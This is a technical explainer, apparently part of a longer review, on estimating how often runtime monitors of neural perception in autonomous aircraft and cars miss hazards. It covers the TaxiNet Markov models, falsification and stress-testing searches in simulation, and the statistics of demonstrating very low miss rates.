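The monitor catches 80% of errors, yet it makes leaving the taxiway 29 times less likely. The aircraft has to make at least two undetected errors to leave, and each is five times less likely with the monitor, which gives a factor of 25. The rest of the reduction comes mainly from runs that end early. The monitor stops the aircraft about 23 times for each departure it prevents. Even after a wrong estimate, most stops were unnecessary because the aircraft would have recovered.

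### The TaxiNet case study

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied this method to TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They divided position and heading into three ranges each. In their model, the aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. Their counts for heading, converted to percentages, are as follows:

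| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Their monitor is a set of rules they extracted from the network about the values of individual neurons. An image fails the check if the neuron values it produces match a rule associated with an error of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. After a failed check, the system reads the camera again. After a set number of consecutive failures, it aborts and hands over to a fail-safe such as the pilot.

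Păsăreanu and colleagues entered the pass rate and a new confusion matrix for the passing images into PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in Markov chains. The monitor lowered the calculated probability of both kinds of failure, and the probability of an abort was very small. They chart these results and note that their industrial partner was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities.

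They also calculated confidence intervals, because a finite set of images gives only estimates of the entries. The intervals for a four-step run reach a few per cent at most and are narrower with the monitor. The program that calculates them could not finish longer runs within two hours, while PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps. The intervals cover only the sampling error for images like those in the dataset. They also leave out transitions that never occurred in the data, such as a left heading estimated as right, although zero cases in 2,101 doesn't prove the probability is zero.

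The abort probability is the least convincing result. In the model, each new reading has an 82.1% chance of passing, regardless of earlier readings or the aircraft's position. With a limit of ten failures, the probability of an abort would be 0.179¹⁰ at each step, or about one in a million over 30 steps. But ten readings taken in quick succession show nearly the same scene. If they all passed or failed together, the chance of an abort would be about 18% at each step, and almost every 30-step run would end in one. The actual rate is probably between these two extremes, but it can't be calculated from the confusion matrix. The safety benefit is also uncertain, because it depends on a second look giving a better image.

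### When errors and misses persist

The small taxiway example also assumes that errors and misses are independent from step to step. Suppose instead that the monitor misses every error in 20% of runs, perhaps because of low sun, and catches every error in the rest. It still catches 80% of errors overall, so the table of counts stays the same. But the probability of leaving the taxiway rises from 0.035% to 0.20%, because the aircraft has no protection in those runs. The probability of a needless stop remains 8.8%, so counting needless stops would not reveal the problem.

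The network's errors can persist too. In the table, it confuses one side with the other on 5% of side images. Those images may come from all kinds of runs, but in operation the aircraft reaches a side only after an error, and the cause of that error may still be in view. This happened when TaxiNet followed a stripe at the side of the runway in the simulations of Chakraborty and colleagues. Suppose that the network confuses the sides 50% of the time once the aircraft has drifted. The probabilities of leaving the taxiway within 100 steps are then as follows:

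| | No monitor | Monitor, independent misses | Monitor, misses persist for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent network errors | 1.0% | 0.035% | 0.20% |
| Persistent network errors | 9.9% | 0.35% | 1.9% |

All six results are compatible with the same labeled images. If both kinds of error persist, the hazard is more than 50 times the value first calculated for the monitored aircraft, and higher than the 1.0% that engineers would have calculated for an aircraft without a monitor.

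Driving simulations also show that it matters how long errors last. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) varied how often a car detected the vehicle ahead of it. Collisions became rarer as the detection frequency rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. Even with a low detection frequency, the car could avoid a collision if each gap in detection was short. A safety argument therefore needs an explicit step from single-frame errors to sequences of errors. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a formula for this step that can differ between conditions, because the same error rate may produce long sequences in one condition and isolated errors in another.

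### Separate conditions and ranges of probabilities

If engineers know what makes errors persist, they can include it in the model. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) uses separate confusion matrices for bright and dark conditions. TaxiNet estimated the heading range correctly on 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. Pooling equal numbers of both would give about 73%, which is too low for bright conditions and too high for dark ones.

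For each condition $e$, they calculate two things for a stretch of fixed length. The vector $b_e$ contains the probability of failure from each starting state, and the matrix $A_e$ contains the probabilities of ending in each safe state. If the starting probabilities are $x$, the probability of failure during a bright stretch followed by a dark one is

$$x\,(b_{\text{bright}}+A_{\text{bright}}\,b_{\text{dark}})$$

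The second term accounts for where the aircraft is when the bright stretch ends. Watson and colleagues also derive limits that hold for any order of conditions, so engineers don't need to predict when it will get dark. Engineers still need a dataset for each condition. Errors within a condition are also still independent in the model, so a misleading stripe that appears on only some bright runways would remain a problem.

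Another approach is to replace each probability with a range and calculate the worst case. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) does this for automatic braking in the CARLA simulator and proves that its models are conservative with high probability. The protection this gives depends on where the range comes from. In the taxiway example, sampling error alone gives a range of about 4.6% to 5.4% for the probability of confusing the sides, far below the 50% for persistent errors. A range wide enough to include 50% would account for persistent errors, but it might also lead engineers to reject a system whose errors are independent.

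An even more cautious method assumes nothing about the network's accuracy and calculates which estimates would keep the aircraft safe. Păsăreanu describes it in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a talk on later work. When the aircraft is far to the right and turned to the right, three of the nine possible combinations of estimated position and heading are acceptable, including two wrong ones. A monitor derived from this analysis tolerates harmless errors but blocks the system whenever the estimates violate the calculated condition. Păsăreanu notes that blocking the system is safe but prevents it from operating, so the probability of a violation still matters.

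### Combining several monitors

A safety argument usually depends on more than one assumption. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) give each assumption a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds, called its confidence. They adjust each monitor on recorded data so that, for example, the assumption holds in about 90% of the cases where the monitor outputs 0.9. They then combine the confidences into a single confidence in the whole safety guarantee.

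If safety requires two assumptions to hold and each has a confidence of 0.9, multiplying them gives 0.81, which is correct if the assumptions are independent. If fog would break both at once, the true probability could be as high as 0.9, so the product is too cautious and may cause false alarms. For two redundant sensors, where one working sensor is enough, assuming independence can be too optimistic. It gives a confidence of 0.99, but if both sensors always fail together, the true probability is 0.9 and the chance of failure is ten times as high as calculated.

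For the product of two confidences $M_1$ and $M_2$, Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual frequency:

$$\text{ECE}\le\max\!\left[4e_1e_2,\ \sqrt{\text{Var}(M_1)\,\text{Var}(M_2)}+e_1+e_2+e_1e_2\right]$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ bound the largest gaps of the two monitors. The proof assumes, among other things, that the assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known. The proven limit can be loose. It is 0.19 when the gaps are at most 0.05 and each confidence has a standard deviation of 0.3.

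They tested several ways of combining confidences in two simulations. In one, an underpowered car had to climb a hill within a time limit. In the other, an underwater vehicle with a fin that could get stuck had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline. One monitor checked whether the vehicle was in, or had started from, a state that the safety proof covers, and the other checked whether it moved as the model predicted. The table shows how well each method predicted safety.

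| Method | Car: AUROC | Car: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: AUROC | Underwater vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian update | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

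Logistic regression and the Bayesian method learn from data in which both monitors ran together, so they can account for dependence between them. The product doesn't need that data and did nearly as well as logistic regression, so it is a good default when different teams build the monitors.

Ruchkin and colleagues then penalized overconfidence more heavily during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the product's overconfidence but raised its calibration error from 0.11 to 0.31. The heavier penalty would probably cause many more false alarms at the same threshold. For the car, the product remained about as overconfident as before.

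Work from 2026 suggests that combining such evidence is still difficult. According to *CUBICS* (2026), runtime monitors typically report only whether a constraint holds and usually lack a way to carry evidence through a modular safety argument. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) instead describes a monitor that directly produces one estimate of the risk of a future collision, using a Markov model with ranges of probabilities. This approach requires a model of how the whole system behaves.

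### When a calculation can replace simulation

A calculation is most useful for comparing designs. Engineers can change the monitor's threshold, recalculate in a fraction of a second and see how the probabilities of harm and needless stops change. Simulating rare hazards directly can take far longer. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking neural networks by sampling, needs 381 simulated TaxiNet runs to estimate a probability to within 10 percentage points with 99.9% confidence. By the same formula, estimating it to within 0.1 points would take 3.8 million runs, and even that precision is too coarse for the 0.035% probability in the taxiway example.

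The calculated figure may be imprecise. In that example, it is almost proportional to the number of undetected errors at the centre, which is only 4 in 10,000 images. The usual 95% interval for a count of four is 1.1 to 10.2, so the probability of leaving the taxiway could be from about 0.01% to 0.09%, even if all errors are independent.

A calculation can replace simulation if a few states describe the vehicle well, the controller uses only the current estimate, and errors are independent within each modelled condition. If the controller relies on a tracker that retains information from earlier frames, the model must include the tracker's memory. The calculation also can't reveal a cause of errors that is absent from the images.

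The states must also be fine enough for the safety requirement. In Păsăreanu's talk, the middle range for TaxiNet's position extends 2.7 m to either side of the centreline. If the aircraft were 2 m right of the centreline and TaxiNet placed it 1 m left, the estimate would count as correct despite the 3 m error. Boeing's 1.5 m limit lies within this range, so such a model can't show how often the aircraft exceeds the limit.

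Păsăreanu and colleagues planned to validate their models in simulation, and even a few runs can show that errors are not independent. In the taxiway example, engineers could start the aircraft in conditions that cause an error at the centre, then record the next estimate after the aircraft drifts. In 100 such cases, the estimate would give the wrong side about 5 times if errors were independent, and about 50 times if they persisted as in the example.

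## How can simulation find hazards that a monitor misses?

A simulator can create hazards that are absent from the labeled images. Engineers can look for them by falsification, a search for conditions under which the system breaks a stated safety requirement. After each run, the search computes how close the system came to breaking the requirement and uses that number to choose the next conditions.

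*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* applied falsification to TaxiNet, without a monitor, in the flight simulator X-Plane. The 30-second runs varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. If the requirement is to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, the margin is 1.5 m minus the largest deviation in the run. The margin is 0.3 m if the largest deviation is 1.2 m, and −2.5 m if it is 4 m. Because many runs started several metres off the centreline, the aircraft had 10 seconds to get within the limit.

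The aircraft broke this requirement in 45% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9%. The margins also helped to explain these failures. They fluctuated on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the camera's view, but stopped fluctuating when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. When the researchers reran the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimates, all of them met the requirement, so the fault was in the network, not the controller.

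### A requirement for the monitor

A search for hazardous misses needs a requirement that fails only if harm occurs and no alarm came early enough for the fallback to work. Take the car that needs an alarm 1.5 seconds ahead to stop from 30 miles an hour, and suppose it must stay at least 1 m from any pedestrian. Let $d$ be the distance to the pedestrian in metres and $s$ the monitor's score, with an alarm at 0.5 or above. In temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logical statements, the requirement is

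$$\mathbf{G}\big(d<1\ \rightarrow\ \mathbf{O}_{[1.5,\,5]}\,(s\ge 0.5)\big)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", and $\mathbf{O}_{[1.5,\,5]}$ means "at some moment between 1.5 and 5 seconds earlier". Whenever the car is too close to a pedestrian, there must have been an alarm in that window. The 5-second limit prevents an unrelated alarm from earlier in the drive from counting. The margin is

$$\rho=\min_t\ \max\!\Big(d(t)-1,\ \max_{t-5\,\le\, t'\,\le\, t-1.5}\frac{s(t')-0.5}{0.5}\Big)$$

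It is negative only if, at some moment, the car is too close and the score has stayed below the threshold throughout the window. Dividing by 0.5 puts the score on a similar scale to the distance, so that neither dominates the search.

During this search, the simulator records alarms but doesn't act on them. Otherwise a timely alarm would stop the car, and engineers couldn't tell whether there had been a hazard. They can then repeat interesting runs with the fallback switched on. Ferreira and colleagues describe earlier work that played the same scenarios with and without the monitor to identify both the accidents it prevented and the unnecessary stops it caused.

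### One search, run by run

In an example with invented numbers, the monitor checks image contrast, and the search varies the rain, the height of the sun ahead, and the time between a pedestrian stepping out and the car arriving.

| Run | Rain | Sun above horizon | Pedestrian steps out | Closest distance | Highest score in the window | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40° | 3.0 s ahead | 0.2 m | 0.85 | 0.70 |
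| 2 | 20% | 50° | 3.5 s ahead | 6.0 m | 0.20 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 40% | 15° | 3.0 s ahead | 2.2 m | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 60% | 40° | 3.0 s ahead | 1.9 m | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 50% | 15° | 3.0 s ahead | 1.3 m | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 45% | 8° | 2.5 s ahead | 0.6 m | 0.46 | −0.08 |
| 7 | 40% | 5° | 2.5 s ahead | 0 m | 0.38 | −0.24 |

The search picks the first three runs at random. Run 1 is dangerous, but heavy rain lowers the contrast and triggers the monitor. Run 4 repeats the same scene with less rain, so the detector works better and the margin rises. Run 5 combines moderate rain with the low sun of run 3, and the margin falls. Runs 6 and 7 continue in that direction and find a miss, in which glare from the wet road hides the pedestrian while the contrast stays high.

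Suppose that in run 6 the score crosses the threshold 0.8 seconds before the car reaches the pedestrian. The car cannot stop in that time, so the run still counts as a miss.

Some runs fail whatever the monitor does, so a search for misses should exclude them. *RESCUE* (2026) identifies such runs for simulated robot arms by restarting failed runs from many checkpoints and testing whether an intervention can still save them. With one robot controller and one type of intervention, only 13 to 18 of 66 failures could be saved from at least one checkpoint, depending on how strict the criterion was. The median last step at which intervening still helped was between 32 and 44, in runs of 220 steps. An alarm at a random time would have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures. A closer check of 20 failures took 35,840 simulated branches, or about 1,800 per failure, which is too many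 for every run in a search but feasible for the few misses it finds.

### A landing system in X-Plane

In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) tested a simulated Beechcraft Baron landing at Ann Arbor with a camera on its tail. A neural network finds the runway in the image, and other programs locate the runway's corners or markings and calculate the aircraft's position. The requirements limit the aircraft's speed in three directions, its sideways deviation and its height during the last 800 m, until it is 15 feet above the ground.

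The researchers first compared these requirements with data from an airliner and a private aircraft. Both flights broke the limit on forward speed. They suspect the measurements were noisy and note that pilots don't have to follow the limits exactly. But if ordinary landings break the limits, a search that uses them will report failures that aren't dangerous.

They then fed the controller the true position and added noise to one quantity at a time, increasing the noise until the falsification tool Breach found a violation. The controller tolerated sideways errors of up to 6.5 m and heading errors of up to 2.5 degrees. The camera's average sideways error was about 0.3 m, and landings using the camera met the requirements.

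These limits could serve as perception error bounds for a monitor, but they are probably too high. Breach tested only five noise samples at each level. If 10% of the possible noise sequences caused a violation, five random samples would miss all of them 59% of the time. The camera's errors also affect several quantities at once, and the tests included no wind. A monitor that used 6.5 m as its bound might therefore raise no alarm during a dangerous error and still meet its specification.

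In another test, Shoouri and colleagues started the aircraft from a 21 × 21 grid of positions up to 10 m off the correct path, sideways and vertically. Using its true position, the aircraft met the requirements from starts between 6 m to one side and 7 m to the other, and from 9 m below the path to 8 m above it. Using the camera, both ranges shrank, and the acceptable area was about 40% smaller. Its edges were also blurred, so a coarse search could easily miss an isolated failure. Many failures occurred when the aircraft swung so far that the runway left the image. The study had no runtime monitor, but these failures would be a good test for one, because a monitor that checks only detected runways would have nothing to check.

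### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification accepts any failure, however improbable. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable one. It chooses a disturbance $a_t$ at each time step and maximizes

$$\prod_t p(a_t)\quad\text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

where $p(a_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied this method to an aircraft that taxis by camera. In 400 ordinary simulated runs, the aircraft was never more than about 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds. The researchers then searched for sequences of small pixel changes that would push it 10 m off the centreline. For each image, a verification tool calculated which change of a given size would alter the steering most.

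The search found no failure when pixel changes were limited to 2.7% of the brightness range, but at 2.8% the aircraft left the taxiway after 26 steps. At 3.5%, pushing the aircraft left at every step didn't make it leave the taxiway, but the search found that pushing it right and then left did. Random changes of the same size never moved it more than 5 m. The search also showed that the network was easiest to mislead in the gaps between the centreline's dashes, which 400 successful runs had not revealed.

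These sequences are much less likely in reality than rain or glare, because weather isn't chosen for its effect on a particular network. The result also depends on an assumed distribution in which smaller pixel changes are more probable. It is good evidence of a weakness but provides little information about how often the weakness would matter.

In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) chose more realistic disturbances. They added simulated rain to 123 lidar recordings of real drives in clear weather and searched for sequences of rain effects that made the software lose track of a vehicle or misplace it by more than 2 m. The table compares this search with random sampling. The last two columns are calculated from the average time per scene (90 minutes for the search and 60 for random sampling), which is assumed to apply to both kinds of rain.

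| Rain | Scenes with a failure, search | Scenes with a failure, random | Hours per failing scene, search | Hours per failing scene, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy (20–40 mm an hour) | 51% | 25% | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Lighter (5–15 mm an hour) | 32% | 22% | 4.7 | 4.5 |

The search found more failures than random sampling in both cases, but in lighter rain it took slightly longer per failure. In one scene, the rain made a neighbouring car that was driving straight appear to turn into the vehicle's lane. Delecki and colleagues note that this could cause needless braking, although a recording can't show whether it would.

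Neither study included a monitor. Engineers could add one and count a run as a failure only if the monitor raised no timely alarm. The search would then look for the most probable miss.

### Searching for a monitor's own errors

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, still listed combining monitors with falsification as future work. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) uses the monitor's mistakes to guide the search. It tested a monitor that reads the messages inside Baidu's driving software Apollo and predicts collisions within the next three seconds. The simulations, run in CARLA, covered highway cut-ins by other cars and crossing traffic at a junction.

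For each run, they averaged the difference between the monitor's score and the correct label. The search favoured scenarios close to earlier ones in which this error was high or varied a lot. After every 20 runs, they retrained the monitor and recalculated the errors. They gave six hours of simulation to this search, to random sampling and to a genetic algorithm that looks for collisions. The table shows how many dangerous frames the retrained versions caught that the original monitor had missed, with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate.

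| How the new runs were chosen | Highway | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 13.5% | 38.8% |
| Genetic search for collisions | 12.9% | 30.2% |
| Search for the monitor's errors | 31.2% | 47.9% |

The search for collisions did no better than random sampling, probably because it kept finding crashes that the monitor already predicted. This result is good evidence for including the monitor in the search objective. But the figures measure the improvement after retraining, not the number of misses found. The search also varied only the traffic, not the weather or light.

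The study also shows why the requirement needs a time window. At the same threshold setting, the original monitor raised an alarm in all 25 highway test runs that ended in a collision, but its published precision implies that it also raised alarms in 42 of the 50 harmless runs. A search that counted an alarm at any time in a run as a detection would have found no misses in this test set, even though the monitor missed about half of the dangerous frames.

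### What a search costs

Random search needs about $1/f$ runs to find a failure that occurs in a share $f$ of the conditions. For TaxiNet, that was about two runs, so a cleverer search would have saved nothing. A miss that occurs in one run out of 10,000 takes about a week to find at one minute per run. But random runs are easy to spread over many computers, and they don't depend on a well-chosen margin.

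Bayesian search fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next run, either where a failure seems likely or where the model is uncertain. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, applied it to a neural network that detects runways, varying only the angle of approach and the distance. They report needing orders of magnitude fewer runs to estimate a failure probability. But the time to fit the statistical model grows with the cube of the number of runs, so the method suits slow simulators with few parameters.

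Evolutionary search mutates or combines the most promising scenarios. It adds little computation per run and can handle many parameters, but it often needs more runs and can get stuck near one kind of failure. The EvoEye comparison shows that evolutionary search can also be worse than random sampling if it optimizes the wrong objective.

Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched around simulated near misses and found 129% more failures than a random approach, 2.5 times as fast. The best search method depends on the problem, and methods can differ greatly in how many simulations they need. On one benchmark in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), the average ranged from 3 to 396 simulations among tools that succeeded in all ten attempts.

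### From a share of failures to a miss rate

A directed search concentrates its runs where failures are common, so the share of runs that fail mostly reflects how the search chose them. Even the 45% failure rate in TaxiNet's random runs is not an operational rate, because the researchers chose how often it rained and how far off the centreline the aircraft started. Engineers interviewed in *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) warned that search can find unrealistic or extremely improbable scenarios, and wanted the search to account for each scenario's probability.

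Importance sampling does this by weighting each run by how much more or less often its conditions occur in operation than in the search. If $p(x)$ is the probability of the conditions $x$ in operation and $q(x)$ their probability in the search, the weight is $w=p(x)/q(x)$, and

$$\text{miss rate}\approx\frac{\text{sum of the weights of all misses}}{\text{sum of the weights of all hazards}}$$

In an example with invented numbers, engineers simulate 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, half of them in low sun and rain. They count a run as a hazard if the car gets too close to a pedestrian without a fallback.

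| Conditions | Share in operation | Runs | Weight | Hazards | Misses | Weighted hazards | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun and rain | 0.2% | 500 | 0.004 | 250 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Other rain | 9.8% | 300 | 0.327 | 30 | 3 | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| Everything else | 90% | 200 | 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | – | 282 | 103 | 19.8 | 1.38 |

The monitor missed 103 of 282 hazards, or 37%, but its weighted miss rate is 1.38/19.8, or 7%. The three misses in other rain add more to the weighted rate than the hundred in low sun, because the car meets the conditions they represent far more often.

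The estimate is fragile, however, because the search included too few runs in ordinary conditions to measure the misses there. If the monitor had missed one of the two hazards in the last group, the rate would have been 30% instead of 7%. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states that the search must at least give some probability to every scenario in which an accident can occur. In practice, it must also include enough runs in common conditions.

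Importance sampling saves a lot of computation when the sampling distribution is well chosen. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used it in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* to estimate accident probabilities on a simulated highway 2 to 20 times as fast as with plain sampling.

Multilevel splitting reaches rare misses in stages. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes how it breaks a small probability into larger ones, using a series of falling margins $\ell_1>\ell_2>\dots>0$:

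$$P(\rho<0)=P(\rho<\ell_1)\;P(\rho<\ell_2\mid\rho<\ell_1)\cdots P(\rho<0\mid\rho<\ell_{K-1})$$

For example, engineers simulate 1,000 runs drawn from operating conditions and keep the 100 with the lowest margins. They vary these to get back to 1,000 runs, accepting only variations that stay below the margin cutoff for those 100 and follow the operating probabilities. If 100 of the 1,000 runs are misses after three such rounds, the probability of a miss is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000 runs. This takes at least 3,700 simulations. Plain sampling would find 0.37 misses on average in that many runs.

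*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) combines splitting with margins from temporal logic. This method outperformed plain and importance sampling on several driving requirements. It works well if the margin falls gradually on the way to a miss. If the 100 runs kept in the first round all involve heavy rain, later rounds may never reach a miss caused by low sun, and the estimate will be too low.

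### Rendered and real images

All of these rates apply to the simulator, which only approximates rain, glare and shadows. A search may find failures caused by rendering flaws that a real camera would never meet, or miss hazards that the simulator can't draw. In the TaxiNet study, for instance, X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%. A search at 10% would have tested dry images, so the lack of an alarm wouldn't show how the monitor responds to drizzle.

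The simulator's record can also be wrong. *ICSFuzz* (2024) found that CARLA's collision detector fails to report some collisions. A search that relies on the detector would discard those runs as harmless, and an evaluator would count any correct alarm in them as false. Recomputing collisions from the recorded positions would be a simple check.

Delecki and colleagues used real recordings, which limits the problem to the simulated rain, but the test is then no longer closed-loop. The artificial weather may still be too easy to recognize, as the earlier comparison of artificial and real fog suggests.

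There is little direct evidence from running the same scenario in a simulator and on a real vehicle. Julian and colleagues left validation on a real aircraft to future work. *MarMot* (2023) tested driving monitors on a small physical rover with a top speed of about 0.4 metres per second, which avoids rendered images but doesn't show whether misses found in simulation recur in reality. Lee and Har's robot-arm tests come closer to a direct comparison. The ranking of two monitors reversed between simulation and the real arm, but the tasks also differed, so rendering may not have been the cause.

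Engineers could recreate some of the simulated misses on a track, with a dummy pedestrian and the same sun angle and timing, and check whether the detector fails at the same point and the monitor's score stays as low. If only half of the misses recur, the simulated miss rate is probably too high for those conditions. To find hazards that the simulator leaves out, engineers need to do the reverse and rebuild real misses in the simulator. If the simulated monitor raises an alarm where the real one did not, the simulation lacks whatever caused the miss.

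## How much testing supports a claim of a very low miss rate?

Suppose engineers recreate 300 hazards on a test track and the monitor catches them all. Its miss rate could still be close to 1%, because a monitor that misses one hazard in 100 has a 5% chance of passing such a test. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000 takes about ten times as many hazards, again with no misses. Some well-known papers argue that no feasible test is long enough to demonstrate the far lower failure rates that regulators expect of aircraft.

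### The rule of three

If a monitor misses each hazard with probability $q$, independently of the others, it catches all of $n$ hazards with probability $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper limit $q_U$ is the miss rate at which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-q_U)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q_U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the $3/n$ limit comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. An upper limit of 0.001 on the miss rate requires 2,995 hazards without a miss. With one miss, the limit is about $4.7/n$, so the same claim requires 4,742 hazards. With two misses, it requires 6,294.

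Engineers have to choose the number of hazards before the test. Suppose they plan for 2,995 and extend the test to 4,742 if the monitor misses one. With this rule, a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.001 passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it can pass at either stage.

Even good monitors often fail such a test. A monitor that misses one hazard in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 2,995 hazards. To be fairly sure of passing, a monitor has to be about ten times better than the claim. If it misses one hazard in 10,000, its chance of passing is 74%.

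### Hazards, not kilometres or frames

The $n$ in these formulas is the number of hazardous events. With one hazard every 28 hours of driving, as in the earlier threshold example, encountering 2,995 hazards takes about 83,000 hours, or 3.3 million kilometres at 40 kilometres an hour. A company that reports 100,000 kilometres without a miss has evidence from about 90 hazards, enough to support only a claim that the miss rate is below 3.3%.

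The total number of decisions is also a poor denominator for the miss rate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an invented log in which a driving monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. The misses are 0.004% of all decisions, but if only 50 of the decisions concerned a real hazard, the miss rate is 4%. The paper's method puts an upper bound on the share of all decisions that are wrong. Like accuracy, that share is a poor guide to the miss rate when hazards are rare.

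Counting frames inflates the evidence most. Suppose a test set has 100,000 frames on which the perception error exceeds its bound, and the monitor flags every one. The frames come from 40 stretches of low sun, each a little over four minutes long at 10 frames a second. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the miss rate of 0.003% if each frame counts as a trial, but if each stretch counts as one, $n=40$ and the limit is 7.2%, 2,400 times as high.

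The truth can lie between these two figures if the monitor's results vary within a stretch. For equally long events, the number of independent frames that would carry the same information, called the effective sample size, is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the number of frames, $m$ the number per event and $\rho$ the correlation between the results for two frames of the same event. If $\rho$ is 1, the 100,000 frames are worth 40. At 0.1 they are worth about 400, and even at 0.01 fewer than 4,000.

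### Resampling by episode

If the monitor missed some frames, engineers can estimate from the data how much the correlation between frames matters. Suppose it missed 2,000 of the 100,000 frames, all in one of the 40 stretches. The miss rate per frame is 2%, and the usual formula for independent frames gives a 95% interval of 1.9% to 2.1%.

To resample by episode, a program draws 40 stretches at random, with replacement, from the original 40 and computes the miss rate over all their frames. It repeats this several thousand times. The bad stretch is absent from about 36% of the draws, appears once in 37%, and appears two or more times in the rest, so the computed rates are 0%, 2%, 4% and so on. The middle 95% of them run from 0% to 6%. That interval is about 35 times as wide as the first one, and it better reflects the uncertainty, because a new set of 40 stretches could easily contain no bad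 stretches, or three. In this example $\rho$ is 0.8, and the 100,000 frames provide about as much information as 50 independent ones.

Resampling doesn't work when there are no misses, because every draw gives a rate of zero. The rule of three, applied to events, works better in that case. With either method, the engineers have to choose the right unit. If the 40 stretches came from five evenings on the same road, the evenings may be the independent units, and five evenings without a miss can only support an upper limit of 45% on the miss rate.

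### Splitting the hazard rate in two

A safety argument usually needs the hourly rate of undetected perception failures, which is the perception failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor misses a failure. If the network fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, an undetected failure occurs once in a million hours. Both figures look much easier to establish than their product.

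However, the split saves no time by itself. At one failure per 1,000 hours, collecting 2,995 failures takes 3 million hours of operation, and that many hours without an undetected failure would support the limit of one in a million directly. The split helps only if the engineers can produce failures faster than they occur in operation, and the mix of failures may then differ from the mix in operation.

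The table shows why the difference matters. It uses invented figures for one perception network and two possible monitors.

| Conditions | Share of drives | Drives in which the network fails | Failures missed by monitor A | Failures missed by monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 50% |
| Low sun | 10% | 1 in 100 | 50% | 5% |

In 100,000 drives the network fails 109 times, 100 of them in low sun. Monitor A's miss rate, averaged over drives, is 9.5%. Multiplying that rate by the 109 failures gives about 10 undetected failures, but the actual number is 50 because nearly all the failures occur in low sun, where the monitor is weak. For monitor B, the same calculation gives 50, but the actual number is between 9 and 10.

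Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, derive the general formula for any program with a checker that looks for errors in its output. If $\theta(x)$ is the probability that the program fails on input $x$, and $m(x)$ the probability that the checker misses such a failure, then

$$P(\text{undetected failure})=E[\theta(X)]\,E[m(X)]+\text{Cov}\big(\theta(X),m(X)\big)$$

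The covariance is positive for monitor A and negative for monitor B. Popov and Strigini stress that its sign is unknown in general, so omitting it doesn't give a safe bound.

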